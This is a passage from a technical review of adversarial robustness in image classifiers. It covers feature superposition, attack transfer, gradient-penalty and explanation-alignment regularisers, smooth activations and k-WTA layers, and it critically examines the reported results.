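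The network is linear. An encoder Wₑ maps the input to a hidden layer h with fewer dimensions than there are classes, and the score of class c is w_c · h, where w_c is that class's direction. To turn a prediction of class j into class k, an attacker has to raise the score of k relative to that of j. A perturbation δ changes the difference between them by (w_k − w_j) · Wₑδ. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best choice is therefore

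δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)

As in the previous section, an ℓ2 attacker should follow the gradient, which can be written here in terms of class directions. In the trained models, the encoder wrote the evidence for each class along nearly the same direction that the network later used to read it. To make the network mistake class j for class k, the best change to an input belonging to class i is then proportional to wᵢ · (w_k − w_j), where wᵢ is the direction for class i. The attack changes only the inputs for j and k if all the class directions are at right angles, but it also alters the evidence for other classes if the directions overlap.

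PGD found almost the same perturbations as the formula. The cosine similarity between their directions, where 1 means identical, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored about zero. This agreement is weak evidence about superposition, because in a linear network the formula gives the best direction whether or not the classes overlap, and an effective gradient attack should find it. Shi and colleagues also note that the formula alone does not establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

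Removing the overlap is a better test. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Each score then depended only on the evidence for its own class, so any change large enough to alter the prediction altered the correct label too. Stevinson and colleagues also measured robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 while adding classes to hidden layers of fixed width:

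| Width of the hidden layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The figures for one class per dimension look inconsistent with the result that no attacks succeeded. The missing percentage points may be errors on clean inputs, or perturbations that also changed the correct label, but the paper does not reconcile the two results. Adding classes also gives a network more ways to be wrong, but that can't explain the whole decline, since robust accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions and only 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions.

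In another control, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class direction to be at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs.

Barsbey and colleagues linked vulnerability to layers in which a few singular values dominate, but the class directions also matter, because two layers of the same rank can have quite different weaknesses. For example, three classes might lie in a plane, with w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). If class 3 points halfway between w₁ and w₂, its overlap with w₂ − w₁ is zero, so the best attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves class 3's inputs unchanged. If class 3 points along (1, −1)/√2 instead, the overlap is −√2, and the attack changes class 3's inputs more than those of class 1 or class 2.

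### Why attacks transfer between models

Rotating all of a model's directions together leaves their overlaps unchanged. Stevinson and colleagues use this to prove that two models have the same best attacks if their encoders and class directions differ only by a rotation or reflection. Attacks should therefore transfer between independently trained models to the extent that the models' features are arranged alike.

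One experiment varied how often the inputs for different classes occurred together. With independent inputs, separately trained models arranged their classes in unrelated ways, and 5% of attacks on one model worked on another. When the inputs came in pairs that were active together, 33% of attacks transferred. When each class tended to be active together with its neighbours in a fixed circular order, the models learned nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred.

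Stevinson and colleagues attribute the trend to interference during training. Features that are often active together would often interfere with each other, so training favours arrangements that prevent this. The more such constraints the data impose, the fewer arrangements remain. Ilyas and colleagues also trace adversarial examples to the training data, but they attribute them to brittle patterns that predict the label. In the toy classifier, every input is legitimate evidence, and the data matter because they determine which features overlap.

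### What adversarial training does to overlap

If feature overlap (superposition) causes adversarial vulnerability, training against attacks might reduce it. Elhage and colleagues tried this briefly, attacking one randomly chosen feature at a time. Superposition fell, but it disappeared completely only when the attack vectors were 80% as long as the input vector.

Gorton and Lewis ran a fuller test with an attack budget of a tenth of the input length. They trained a second set of models for 150,000 steps, with clean and attacked inputs counting equally in the loss. These models had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable than ordinary models trained on data of the same sparsity. Because sparsity was matched, changes in it don't confound the comparison. In one pair they examined closely, the average interference between different features was about twice as high in the ordinary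 model. An attack on that model activated many interfering features, whereas in the robust model attacked inputs activated about as few as clean inputs did.

The surviving features kept very similar arrangements. Some of the robust models also resisted attack better than expected from their number of features per dimension, which is further evidence that the pattern of interference affects robustness.

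Elimadi's *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* examines which features adversarial training removes from the same kind of model. He counted a feature as dropped if its direction was shorter than 0.01. On data where all features had the same scale, adversarially trained models dropped more features than ordinary ones at four sparsity levels between 0.78 and 0.90. The features they kept tended to form antipodal pairs, the arrangement at which Gorton and Lewis saw vulnerability dip. Elimadi left out sparsities of 0.98 and above because both kinds of model represented every feature there. This limits his explanation, since superposition is greatest when features are sparsest.

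He then built a dataset in which he chose which features were robust. He multiplied 30 features by 6 and called them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. At all four sparsity levels, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. At the two highest levels, the ordinary model dropped none.

The design nearly guarantees this result. In Elimadi's data, each feature starts as a random number between 0 and 1 and becomes zero unless it exceeds S, so its average square before scaling is (1 − S³)/3. The average squared length of a whole input is therefore

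(30 × 6² + 70 × 0.2²) × (1 − S³)/3

This comes to about 98 at S = 0.90 and 190 at S = 0.78, which implies typical input lengths of about 9 to 14. The attack budget is a tenth of that, or about 0.9 to 1.4, while no non-robust feature exceeds 0.2. At S = 0.90, about seven non-robust features are active at a time, with a combined length of about 0.5, so an attacker could erase all of them at once using just over half the budget.

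The model also loses little by dropping the non-robust features, since missing one at full strength adds 0.04 to the squared error, compared with 36 for a robust feature. Their small size can't fully explain why they were dropped, because the ordinary models kept them at high sparsity. The experiment therefore shows that adversarial training can remove features that an attacker is able to erase completely. It is much weaker evidence about the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, who defined them by their correlation with a label. Elimadi's model has no labels, and he describes his version as an approximation. A more informative test would give features a range of strengths above and below the attack budget and find the strength at which the model starts to drop them.

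Adversarial training may also work by adding features. Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock, and researchers understand unusually well how small networks learn it. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle, at several frequencies, and combines the two angles into one for the answer. *Attacking the Representation Manifold* (2026) uses this knowledge to predict attacks, which can shift an angle or change the strength of a frequency. Successful projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks concentrated on the frequencies the network used, and attacks limited to those frequencies were competitive with PGD. Overlap between two models' features also predicted how well attacks transferred between them.

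For adversarial training, however, the same analysis predicts that a network becomes more robust by using a broader set of frequencies. This is the opposite of Elimadi's result, but it fits Bereska and colleagues' finding that adversarial training can increase the number of effective features. A model with 20 dimensions for 100 features cannot give each feature its own dimension, so dropping features may be its only way to reduce interference. The drop in features may therefore result from the tight bottleneck rather than from robustness in general.

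### From toy models to image classifiers

In a full-sized network, researchers know neither the features nor their directions, so they rely on indirect measures. Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on ResNet-18 image classifiers that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 or 5. With the same number of units active, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust classifiers more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this to mean that those classifiers have less superposition, because an SAE of fixed size should do better when it has fewer features to represent.

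Gorton and Lewis say they cannot think of a change other than reduced feature overlap that would lower the reconstruction error. But robust networks might produce simpler activations, confined to fewer directions, which would be easier to reconstruct whatever the overlap. Their experiment standardised the activations, which removes differences in scale but not in complexity. Even if features do become more separable, the computation may not become easier to follow, as Elimadi found when he compared circuits in two versions of GPT-2 Small.

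The paper also leaves some doubt about which network it used. It gives widths of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 for the four stages. These match ResNet-50, whereas a standard ResNet-18 has widths of 64, 128, 256 and 512. The comparison between the classifiers could still hold if they all shared one architecture.

Gorton and Lewis also counted how many SAE units an image activates. In the last stage, clean images activated 126 units on average, images altered by the one-step attack 128, and images altered by PGD 351. They had expected attacks to activate more features, and PGD did so, but the one-step attack barely changed the count. The increase under PGD could also come from the SAE's handling of activations unlike those it was trained on.

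Stevinson and colleagues avoided SAEs by studying the final layer, where each class has a known direction. They trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, and inserted a narrow linear layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they compared the perturbation's effect on every class score, estimated from the gradients, with the effect predicted by the overlap of each class direction with w_t − w_s, where s is the original class and t the new one. They left out s and t, whose values would match in any successful attack.

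On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the lists was 0.89 with a bottleneck of two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. In one example, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". ResNet-50 showed the same trend, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.33. Its clean accuracy fell only from 97.2% to 94.5% at the tightest bottleneck, so poor accuracy does not explain the pattern.

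Geometry may explain part of the correlation. A class score changes only when the hidden layer moves along that class's direction, so the correlation depends on whether the attack moves the hidden layer along w_t − w_s. A successful attack must move it at least partly that way, and in two dimensions there is little room to move in any other. This alone would produce some increase in correlation at tighter bottlenecks.

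The vision transformers remained vulnerable to attack whether they had 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Accuracy under PGD at a budget of 2/255 stayed between 11.5% and 13.8%, while clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1% and accuracy on images with blur, noise or weather effects rose from 50.2% to 77.2%. Stevinson and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that adversarial vulnerability is not just a symptom of low capacity. But giving the classes enough dimensions to avoid crowding also did almost nothing to protect the transformers, whereas the same change eliminated successful attacks in the toy classifier. The transformers' remaining weakness may come from overlap in earlier layers, which this experiment did not measure, or from something other than superposition.

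Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. They expect an attack to exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, which may be superposition only when the model has little spare capacity. The learned class geometry can also lose its structure. When they started from a transformer pretrained on millions of images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%, and the class directions were almost evenly spaced, in an order that varied between training runs.

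A network can also develop a bottleneck during training, even if its architecture has none. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with 384 dimensions and no narrow layer, and varied the weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. As they raised its strength from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual attack effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They warn that ordinary regularisation may create vulnerability in this way, but these measurements concern the form of successful attacks, not how often attacks succeed. Barsbey and colleagues found that robust accuracy rose and then fell under a similar penalty, which suggests that the penalty's strength may determine whether it helps or harms.

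## Trials of regularisers that act on a model's explanations

Attackers follow the input gradient and saliency maps display it, so a penalty on the gradient may change both a model's robustness and its explanations. Some researchers have tried to shrink the gradient, while others have tried to concentrate it on the relevant parts of an image.

### The first penalty and the attacks it resisted

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks to minimise

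H(y, ŷ) + λ‖∇ₓH(y, ŷ)‖₂²

where H is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, y the correct label and ŷ the predicted probabilities. Drucker and Le Cun had proposed nearly the same penalty in 1992 to help networks generalise. They called it double backpropagation, because the trainer has to compute the gradient with respect to the input and then differentiate it again with respect to the weights. Each training step took slightly more than twice as long as an ordinary one, compared with about three times for one-step adversarial training.

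Ross and Doshi-Velez tested the penalty on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and notMNIST (letters in many typefaces), and compared it with adversarial training that used the one-step attack at a budget of 0.3. They found the penalty most useful against transferred attacks, which were made to fool a different model. Adversarial training sometimes did slightly better at budgets up to 0.3, but the penalty generally did better at larger ones. Clean accuracy usually changed little.

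Penalised models did much less well against attacks that used their own gradients, and Ross and Doshi-Velez wrote that they "seem vulnerable". Examples made for a penalised model also fooled every other model equally well. On SVHN, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best results against direct attacks and most transferred ones, but even this combination failed against examples transferred from a penalised model.

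Resistance to transferred attacks may only mean that a model has different weaknesses from the model the attacker used. In the same experiments, defensively distilled networks had misleadingly high scores against the one-step attack because their gradients were often so close to zero that the attack left the image unchanged. Their apparent robustness disappeared when the perturbation came from another model. All the accuracy tests used single-step attacks, so they do not show how well the penalty would have worked against PGD.

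### How people judged the errors

Ross and Doshi-Velez also used an attack that changes a few influential pixels at a time until the model predicts a chosen target class or the total change reaches a generous limit. On penalised models, the attack often turned a digit into an image that looked like the target class. Counting such an image as a model error would be misleading, so they asked 11 people to judge the altered images.

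Each person viewed 30 altered digits, ten for each of three models, without being told the original labels. They named the most and second most plausible digits, or answered that none was plausible. The SVHN images came from a different attack, which takes repeated gradient steps towards the target class.

| Judgement | Ordinary model | Distilled model | Model with gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
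| MNIST: target judged most plausible | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| MNIST: error judged reasonable | 26.0% | 23.5% | 41.8% |
| SVHN: target judged most plausible | 40.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% |
| SVHN: error judged reasonable | 63.3% | 25.4% | 81.5% |

The penalised models' errors made more sense to people on both datasets. Participants called some of the altered images "actually fairly convincing" and thought spurious noise was enough to fool the other models.

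However, this was a pilot study, and the percentages are consistent with only 50 to 60 ratings per model on each dataset. For reasonable errors, the differences between ordinary and penalised models had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08. An error also counted as reasonable if the person found the image unrecognisable, so the measure includes both convincing changes and ruined images. The study gives some evidence that the penalty makes errors easier to understand than ordinary training does. Its main limitation is that it did not include an adversarially trained model, so it gives no evidence that the penalty does this better than adversarial training.

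### Matching a target map

A small gradient can still point in an unhelpful direction. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, treated size and direction as separate terms:

L − λ_d cos(J_c, I) + λ_m‖J_c‖

Here J_c is the gradient of the correct class's score and I is a target saliency map. The cosine ignores length, so the second term rewards only alignment between J_c and I, while the third penalises the magnitude of J_c.

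The best target maps came from an adversarially trained network. Noack and colleagues averaged its gradients over 50 noisy copies of each image, a method called SmoothGrad, and set small values to zero. They didn't propose this as a practical defence, since it requires training a robust network first. *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (2019) similarly used input gradients to transfer robustness from one model to another.

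The most informative control scrambled the pixels of each target map. The scrambled map had the same values as the original but no meaningful pattern, while the penalty on size stayed in place. These are the results for a large network on CIFAR-10 under 40-step PGD, with ℓ∞ budgets:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
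| Scrambled map | 85.7% | 29.2% | 1.9% |
| Map from an ordinary network | 84.4% | 28.0% | 1.8% |
| Penalty on the size of every class's gradient | 85.4% | 32.3% | 2.5% |
| Map from an adversarially trained network | 85.7% | 46.6% | 14.3% |
| Adversarial training | 90.3% | 59.4% | 25.4% |

The scrambled and unscrambled maps led to the same clean accuracy, but the unscrambled maps raised robust accuracy by 17 percentage points at 4/255. Adversarial training still did better on every measure, even though it used ℓ2 attacks and the test used ℓ∞ attacks.

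On MNIST, Noack and colleagues scrambled between 10% and 100% of the pixels in the target explanations. As they scrambled more, both robust accuracy and the size of the gradients fell. If robustness depended only on gradient size, it should have improved. Scrambled targets also interfere with classification, as clean accuracy dropped from 98.1% to 97.4%, and this may explain part of the decline in robust accuracy.

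SmoothGrad maps usually worked better than raw gradients from the same robust network. Noack and colleagues take this as evidence that readable gradients help beyond copying the robust network. But averaging may just produce a cleaner copy of that network's gradients. On CIFAR-10, SmoothGrad maps from an ordinary network worked no better than scrambled ones, which suggests that the useful information came from the earlier adversarial training and not from the smoothing.

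### Stable and selective explanations

*Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) penalises changes in an explanation when the image is perturbed. The penalty applies to "complete" explanations, in which the pixel contributions add up to the class score. If a perturbation changes a score, the pixel contributions must therefore change by at least as much in total.

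To change a prediction, an attacker must close the gap between the correct class's score and a target class's score. The penalty therefore adds up the absolute changes in both classes' maps. If the total stays smaller than the original gap, the target class cannot overtake the correct one. A penalty on the correct class's map alone would miss attacks that mainly raise the target's score. The paper reports that the two-class penalty improved robustness even without an adversarial classification loss, and that an earlier method based on stable explanations became less effective as attacks grew stronger. Limiting changes in a complete explanation also limits changes in the scores, so the two-class penalty's success does not show that clear explanations cause robustness.

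Penalties can also act on selected pixels. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* multiplies the gradient by a mask, A, that marks the inputs an expert considers irrelevant:

L + λ₁ Σ (A_d · ∂(Σ log ŷ_k)/∂x_d)²

The inner sum runs over the classes k and the outer sum over the inputs d. If A marks every input, the penalty shrinks the whole gradient. The thesis's method shrinks irrelevant gradients instead of enlarging relevant ones, because even an important input should have a small gradient when the image is far from the decision boundary. The penalty was originally designed to stop models from relying on misleading patterns in their training data.

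Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization*, replaced the expert with an automatic saliency map. Their loss was

L + λ_m Σ (s_d · ∂L/∂x_d)² + λ_j‖J(x)‖²_F

The Jacobian J contains the gradients of all the model's outputs, and s_d is 1 where the map's saliency is below a threshold and 0 elsewhere. To produce the map, a small additional network learns to turn the gradient at a noisy copy of the image into something that looks like the original image.

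Liu and colleagues reported a clean accuracy of 90.1% and a robust accuracy of 57.6% under seven-step PGD at 8/255 for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.0% and 46.1% for PGD adversarial training. But another table lists the ResNet-20's robust accuracy as 53.7% under PGD and 57.6% under the weaker one-step attack, so the 57.6% reported for PGD may be a mistake. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the method includes adversarial training. Its algorithm uses only clean images and random noise, but a table caption describes the method as used "with AT".

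Liu and colleagues checked for gradient masking by increasing the attack's number of steps and its budget, and found that accuracy stopped falling at 40 steps or a budget of 0.5. This doesn't rule out masking. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, so a working attack should reduce accuracy to chance or lower. A plateau above chance would be a warning sign of masking.

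They also reported repeating the human experiment with 11 people. The selective penalty scored 20.2% for convincing errors and 45.1% for reasonable ones. The figures for the distilled model and the ordinary gradient penalty are identical to those of Ross and Doshi-Velez, so they were probably copied from that study. The comparison would then be between different groups of people, which makes a difference of four percentage points weak evidence.

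### Gradient penalties on ImageNet

Most researchers had come to regard gradient penalties as much weaker than adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tested them again on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They minimised

λ_CE L + λ_GN (ε/σ)‖∇ₓL‖₁

The penalty uses the ℓ1 norm, which is the recommended choice in theory for an ℓ∞ attack. ε is 4/255, and σ = 0.225 adjusts for the scaling of pixel values. The network was a pretrained Swin Transformer, and training used only clean images. The tests used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, some of which do not need gradients.

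| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 1/255 | AutoAttack at 2/255 | AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at 4/255 and took 63% as much computing time per batch. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points.

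Several checks make gradient masking an unlikely explanation. Doubling the number of attack steps raised AutoAttack's success rate by only 0.02 percentage points, and adding further attacks raised it by 0.08. Examples transferred from the adversarially trained model were less effective than direct attacks, as expected if the penalised model's gradients are informative. Accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew.

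The older failures seem to have been partly due to optimisation. Swin Transformers use smooth activation functions, while many earlier networks used ReLUs, whose slope jumps between 0 and 1 at the bend. A small change in the weights can push a ReLU's input across the bend for a given image and abruptly change the input gradient, but the derivative that training follows doesn't reflect this jump. Smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU round off the bend, so training can reduce the penalty gradually.

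Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested this by replacing the activation functions in a ResNet-50 and giving each version the same training:

| Activation function | Gradient penalty: clean | Gradient penalty: AutoAttack | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

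Smooth activation functions added 23 or 24 percentage points of robust accuracy under the gradient penalty but less than two under adversarial training. All three networks were trained with the same penalty strength, so a weaker penalty might still work with ReLUs. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that training could collapse with a non-adaptive optimiser or too high an initial learning rate, which may have affected earlier trials.

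The remaining gap to adversarial training appears to come from the penalised model's behaviour away from the training images. The two Swin models had similar gradient norms and curvature at the clean images, but both measures rose faster in the penalised model along the direction of an attack, so its linear approximation became inaccurate sooner. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues briefly trained the adversarially trained model further with the penalty applied to attacked images, its robust accuracy rose to 56.5%.

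They also reported a smaller gap on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy at 8/255 was 39.6% with the penalty and 42.1% with adversarial training. The baseline was weak, though, with a clean accuracy of only 69.8%, compared with 87.8% for the adversarially trained network in the study by Crawford and colleagues.

### Training for gradients that people recognise

Adversarially trained models tend to have perceptually aligned gradients. Following such a gradient to make an image more like a cat, for example, adds features that a person associates with cats. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, asked whether training for this property would also produce robustness. Their loss was

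L + λ Σ [1 − cos(∇ₓf_k(x), g(x, k))]

The sum runs over all classes, f_k is the score of class k, and g is a target direction for making the image look more like that class. The loss doesn't penalise the gradient's length, and training uses no attacked images.

The simplest targets point from the current image towards another image of the class, or towards the average of all its training images. A more principled version uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Such a model can estimate the direction that makes an image more probable, with or without a specified class. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two gives the direction that makes the class more probable:

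∇ₓ log p(k|x) = ∇ₓ log p(x|k) − ∇ₓ log p(x)

Diffusion models make these estimates for noisy images, so Ganz and colleagues chose a medium noise level and used the result as an approximation for the clean image. Under AutoAttack, their ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-10 performed as follows:

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
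| Aligned with class averages | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Aligned with diffusion gradients | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial training with ℓ2 attacks | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial training with ℓ∞ attacks | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Alignment produced robustness, but it did not match the better adversarially trained model under either kind of attack. Raising λ improved both alignment and robustness. Results on CIFAR-100 were similar. Alignment with diffusion gradients gave 55.9% clean accuracy and 29.3% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, compared with 58.1% and 30.5% for ℓ2 adversarial training.

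Alignment did better than ℓ∞ adversarial training on STL, which has only 5,000 labelled training images. Clean accuracy was 74.8% with alignment and 54.9% with adversarial training, while robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 was 43.5% with alignment and 28.3% with adversarial training. Alignment also outperformed ℓ2 adversarial training on a vision transformer trained from scratch. Both baselines were weak, because adversarial training is known to work poorly with little data and with transformers trained from scratch. Perhaps more usefully, alignment also helped when added to TRADES, a form of adversarial training, raising ℓ∞ robust accuracy from 43.5% to 45.8% and clean accuracy from 83.0% to 84.6%.

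Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used a much simpler target on ImageNet, training the model to align the direction of its class gradients with an edge map of the image, again without penalising the gradients' length. Clean accuracy was 76.8%, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 35.0%. Edge maps require neither a robust network nor a diffusion model, so this is better evidence than Noack and colleagues had that aligning gradients can produce robustness without copying it from another model.

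In another version, however, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues matched only the gradient's absolute size at each pixel to the edges. The resulting saliency map looked like the image, but the gradient's sign changed rapidly from pixel to pixel, and the model was not robust. A readable saliency map therefore doesn't guarantee robustness. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) found that the perceptual alignment of gradients improved with robustness up to an intermediate level and then declined.

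### Penalties guided by LIME

Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, used another explanation method, LIME, to decide which gradients to shrink. LIME hides different parts of an image, records how the prediction changes and fits a linear model to the results. Wang and colleagues flagged a feature as spurious if LIME gave it a high weight that a reference network did not support, if its gradient was large, or if its LIME weight was unstable. They then masked the flagged features and trained with

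L + αL_adv + λL_reg

where L_adv is the loss on images altered by the one-step attack and L_reg is the average squared gradient over the flagged features. They repeated the process as the explanations changed.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way had a robust accuracy of 71.4% under PGD at a budget of 0.01, compared with 44.1% for the baseline. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 42.0% and 23.1%. But the method includes adversarial training, and Wang and colleagues did not compare it with adversarial training alone, so LIME may have contributed little to the gain. The adversarially trained network of Crawford and colleagues reached 83.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a slightly larger budget of 3/255, but the comparison is rough because the networks and attacks differ.

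The results on corrupted images also look odd. Under the one-step attack at 0.01, the refined model averaged 87.2% on images with added noise, blur or weather effects, but only 72.6% on uncorrupted images. Corruption normally makes the task harder, so the two tests may have used different set-ups.

Wang and colleagues claim improvements "without compromising clean accuracy" in their introduction but mention a minimal loss in their conclusion, and they give no clean accuracy for either model in the text. They tested only the one-step attack and PGD, at budgets from 0.01 to 0.03. They did not use AutoAttack or an adaptive attack designed around the masking and the penalty.

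Their theoretical argument also has a gap. They calculate the model's sensitivity without the flagged features because each has a small gradient, but an ℓ∞ attacker can still change all of them. A thousand gradients of 0.01 add up to 10, and the same accumulation of small effects makes a linear classifier vulnerable.

### Small gradients and well-placed gradients

On ImageNet, penalising gradient size alone produced 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, and rewarding alignment with edges produced 62%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so the two effects must overlap. In the ordinary Swin model, gradients tended to be larger away from edges, with a correlation of −0.45. The gradient penalty changed the correlation to +0.56, the same as adversarial training, although the penalty contained no information about edges.

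Aligning a gradient more closely with its useful part can in turn make the gradient smaller. Suppose the useful part has length 1 and the rest is noise at right angles to it. If the cosine between the whole gradient and its useful part is 0.1, the gradient has length 10. Removing noise until the cosine reaches 0.5 cuts the length to 2, even if the loss has no term for length. This effect may partly explain the results of Ganz and colleagues and of the edge experiment.

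The scrambled maps of Noack and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of penalising gradient size from the effect of the target. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the size penalty with a meaningless target accounted for about 28 percentage points of robust accuracy, and a meaningful target added another 17. At 8/255 the figures were about 2 and 12, so the target mattered more than the size penalty at the larger budget. However, the experiment may underestimate how much reducing gradient size can help, because ReLU networks tolerate strong gradient penalties poorly.

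In smooth networks, most of the robustness gain probably comes from small gradients, and a better gradient direction helps largely by removing the noisy part of the gradient. Direction also seems to matter apart from size, since the MNIST models with better-directed gradients were more robust even though their gradients were larger. A firmer estimate would require comparing smooth networks with equal gradient norms and clean accuracy but different gradient directions.

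## Trials of changed architectures

### Smooth activation functions

Smooth activation functions made gradient penalties effective on ImageNet, and they can also help adversarial training. Adversarial training uses gradients twice, first to construct each attack and then to update the weights. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, argued that the jump in a ReLU's slope weakens both steps. One of the smooth replacements they tried was

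f(x) = (1/α) log(1 + exp(αx))

With α = 10, the slope rises gradually, from 0.27 at x = −0.1 to 0.73 at x = 0.1.

To find out which step mattered, Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that used ReLUs to compute their outputs and the smooth slope only to compute gradients. They measured robust accuracy under 200 steps of PGD at 4/255:

| Use of the smooth slope in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
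|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Constructing attacks | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Updating weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

All four finished networks are ordinary ReLU networks, so the gain of 3.9 percentage points must come from better training rather than from gradients that mislead the test attack. Using the smooth function for the outputs as well raised robust accuracy to 38.7%. The best alternative, SiLU, reached 42.3%, with a clean accuracy of 69.7%. Using more computation to train the ReLU network did not bring similar gains. A two-step training attack raised its robust accuracy by only 0.6 points, and doubling the training time lowered it by 1.8 points.

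*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) describes a later study that confirmed the advantage of smooth functions. The size of the advantage is less certain, because smooth functions added less than two points to adversarial training in the 2024 experiments of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, compared with 9.3 in those of Xie and colleagues. The two groups used different training recipes and different attacks, and Xie and colleagues trained against a low-compute one-step attack, which may have left more room for improvement. The argument for smooth functions is based on how well networks train, not on interpretability.

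### Layers that keep only the largest activations

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, took the opposite approach and made the gradients worse on purpose. Their activation function, k-WTA, compares all the outputs of a layer and keeps only the k largest:

φ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest entries of y, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a layer has outputs of 2.00, 1.01 and 1.00, and k is 2. The first two pass through and the third becomes zero. If an attacker raises the third output to 1.02, it passes through and the second becomes zero. The next layer then loses the second unit's contribution and receives the third's. With a ReLU, the same change would add just 0.02 times the third unit's weights to the next layer's input.

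Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wide layer with random weights, even a small change to the input is very likely to alter which units win. An attacker who follows the gradient soon crosses a jump in the network's output, after which the gradient no longer shows how to change the input. Changes to the weights cause far fewer jumps, so the network can still learn. Their stated aim was to make adversarial examples "evasive rather than eliminated".

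They tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, keeping 10% of the activations in each layer. C&W is another gradient-based attack, and the last column counts an image only by the most damaging of five attacks:

| Training | Activation function | Clean accuracy | PGD | C&W | Worst of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
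| Ordinary | k-WTA | 89.3% | 13.3% | 27.9% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 46.3% | 43.6% | 43.6% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA | 78.9% | 51.4% | 64.4% | 50.7% |

C&W was slightly stronger than PGD against the adversarially trained ReLU network but 13 points weaker than PGD against the k-WTA network trained the same way. This reversal suggests that C&W missed adversarial examples for the k-WTA network. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) classes k-WTA as deliberate gradient masking, and adaptive attacks soon defeated it.

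Xiao and colleagues did not propose k-WTA as an aid to interpretability. The jumps in the network's output make saliency maps less useful, even though a layer with few active units may look easier to inspect. An input gradient describes the network only up to the nearest jump, which may be a tiny distance away.

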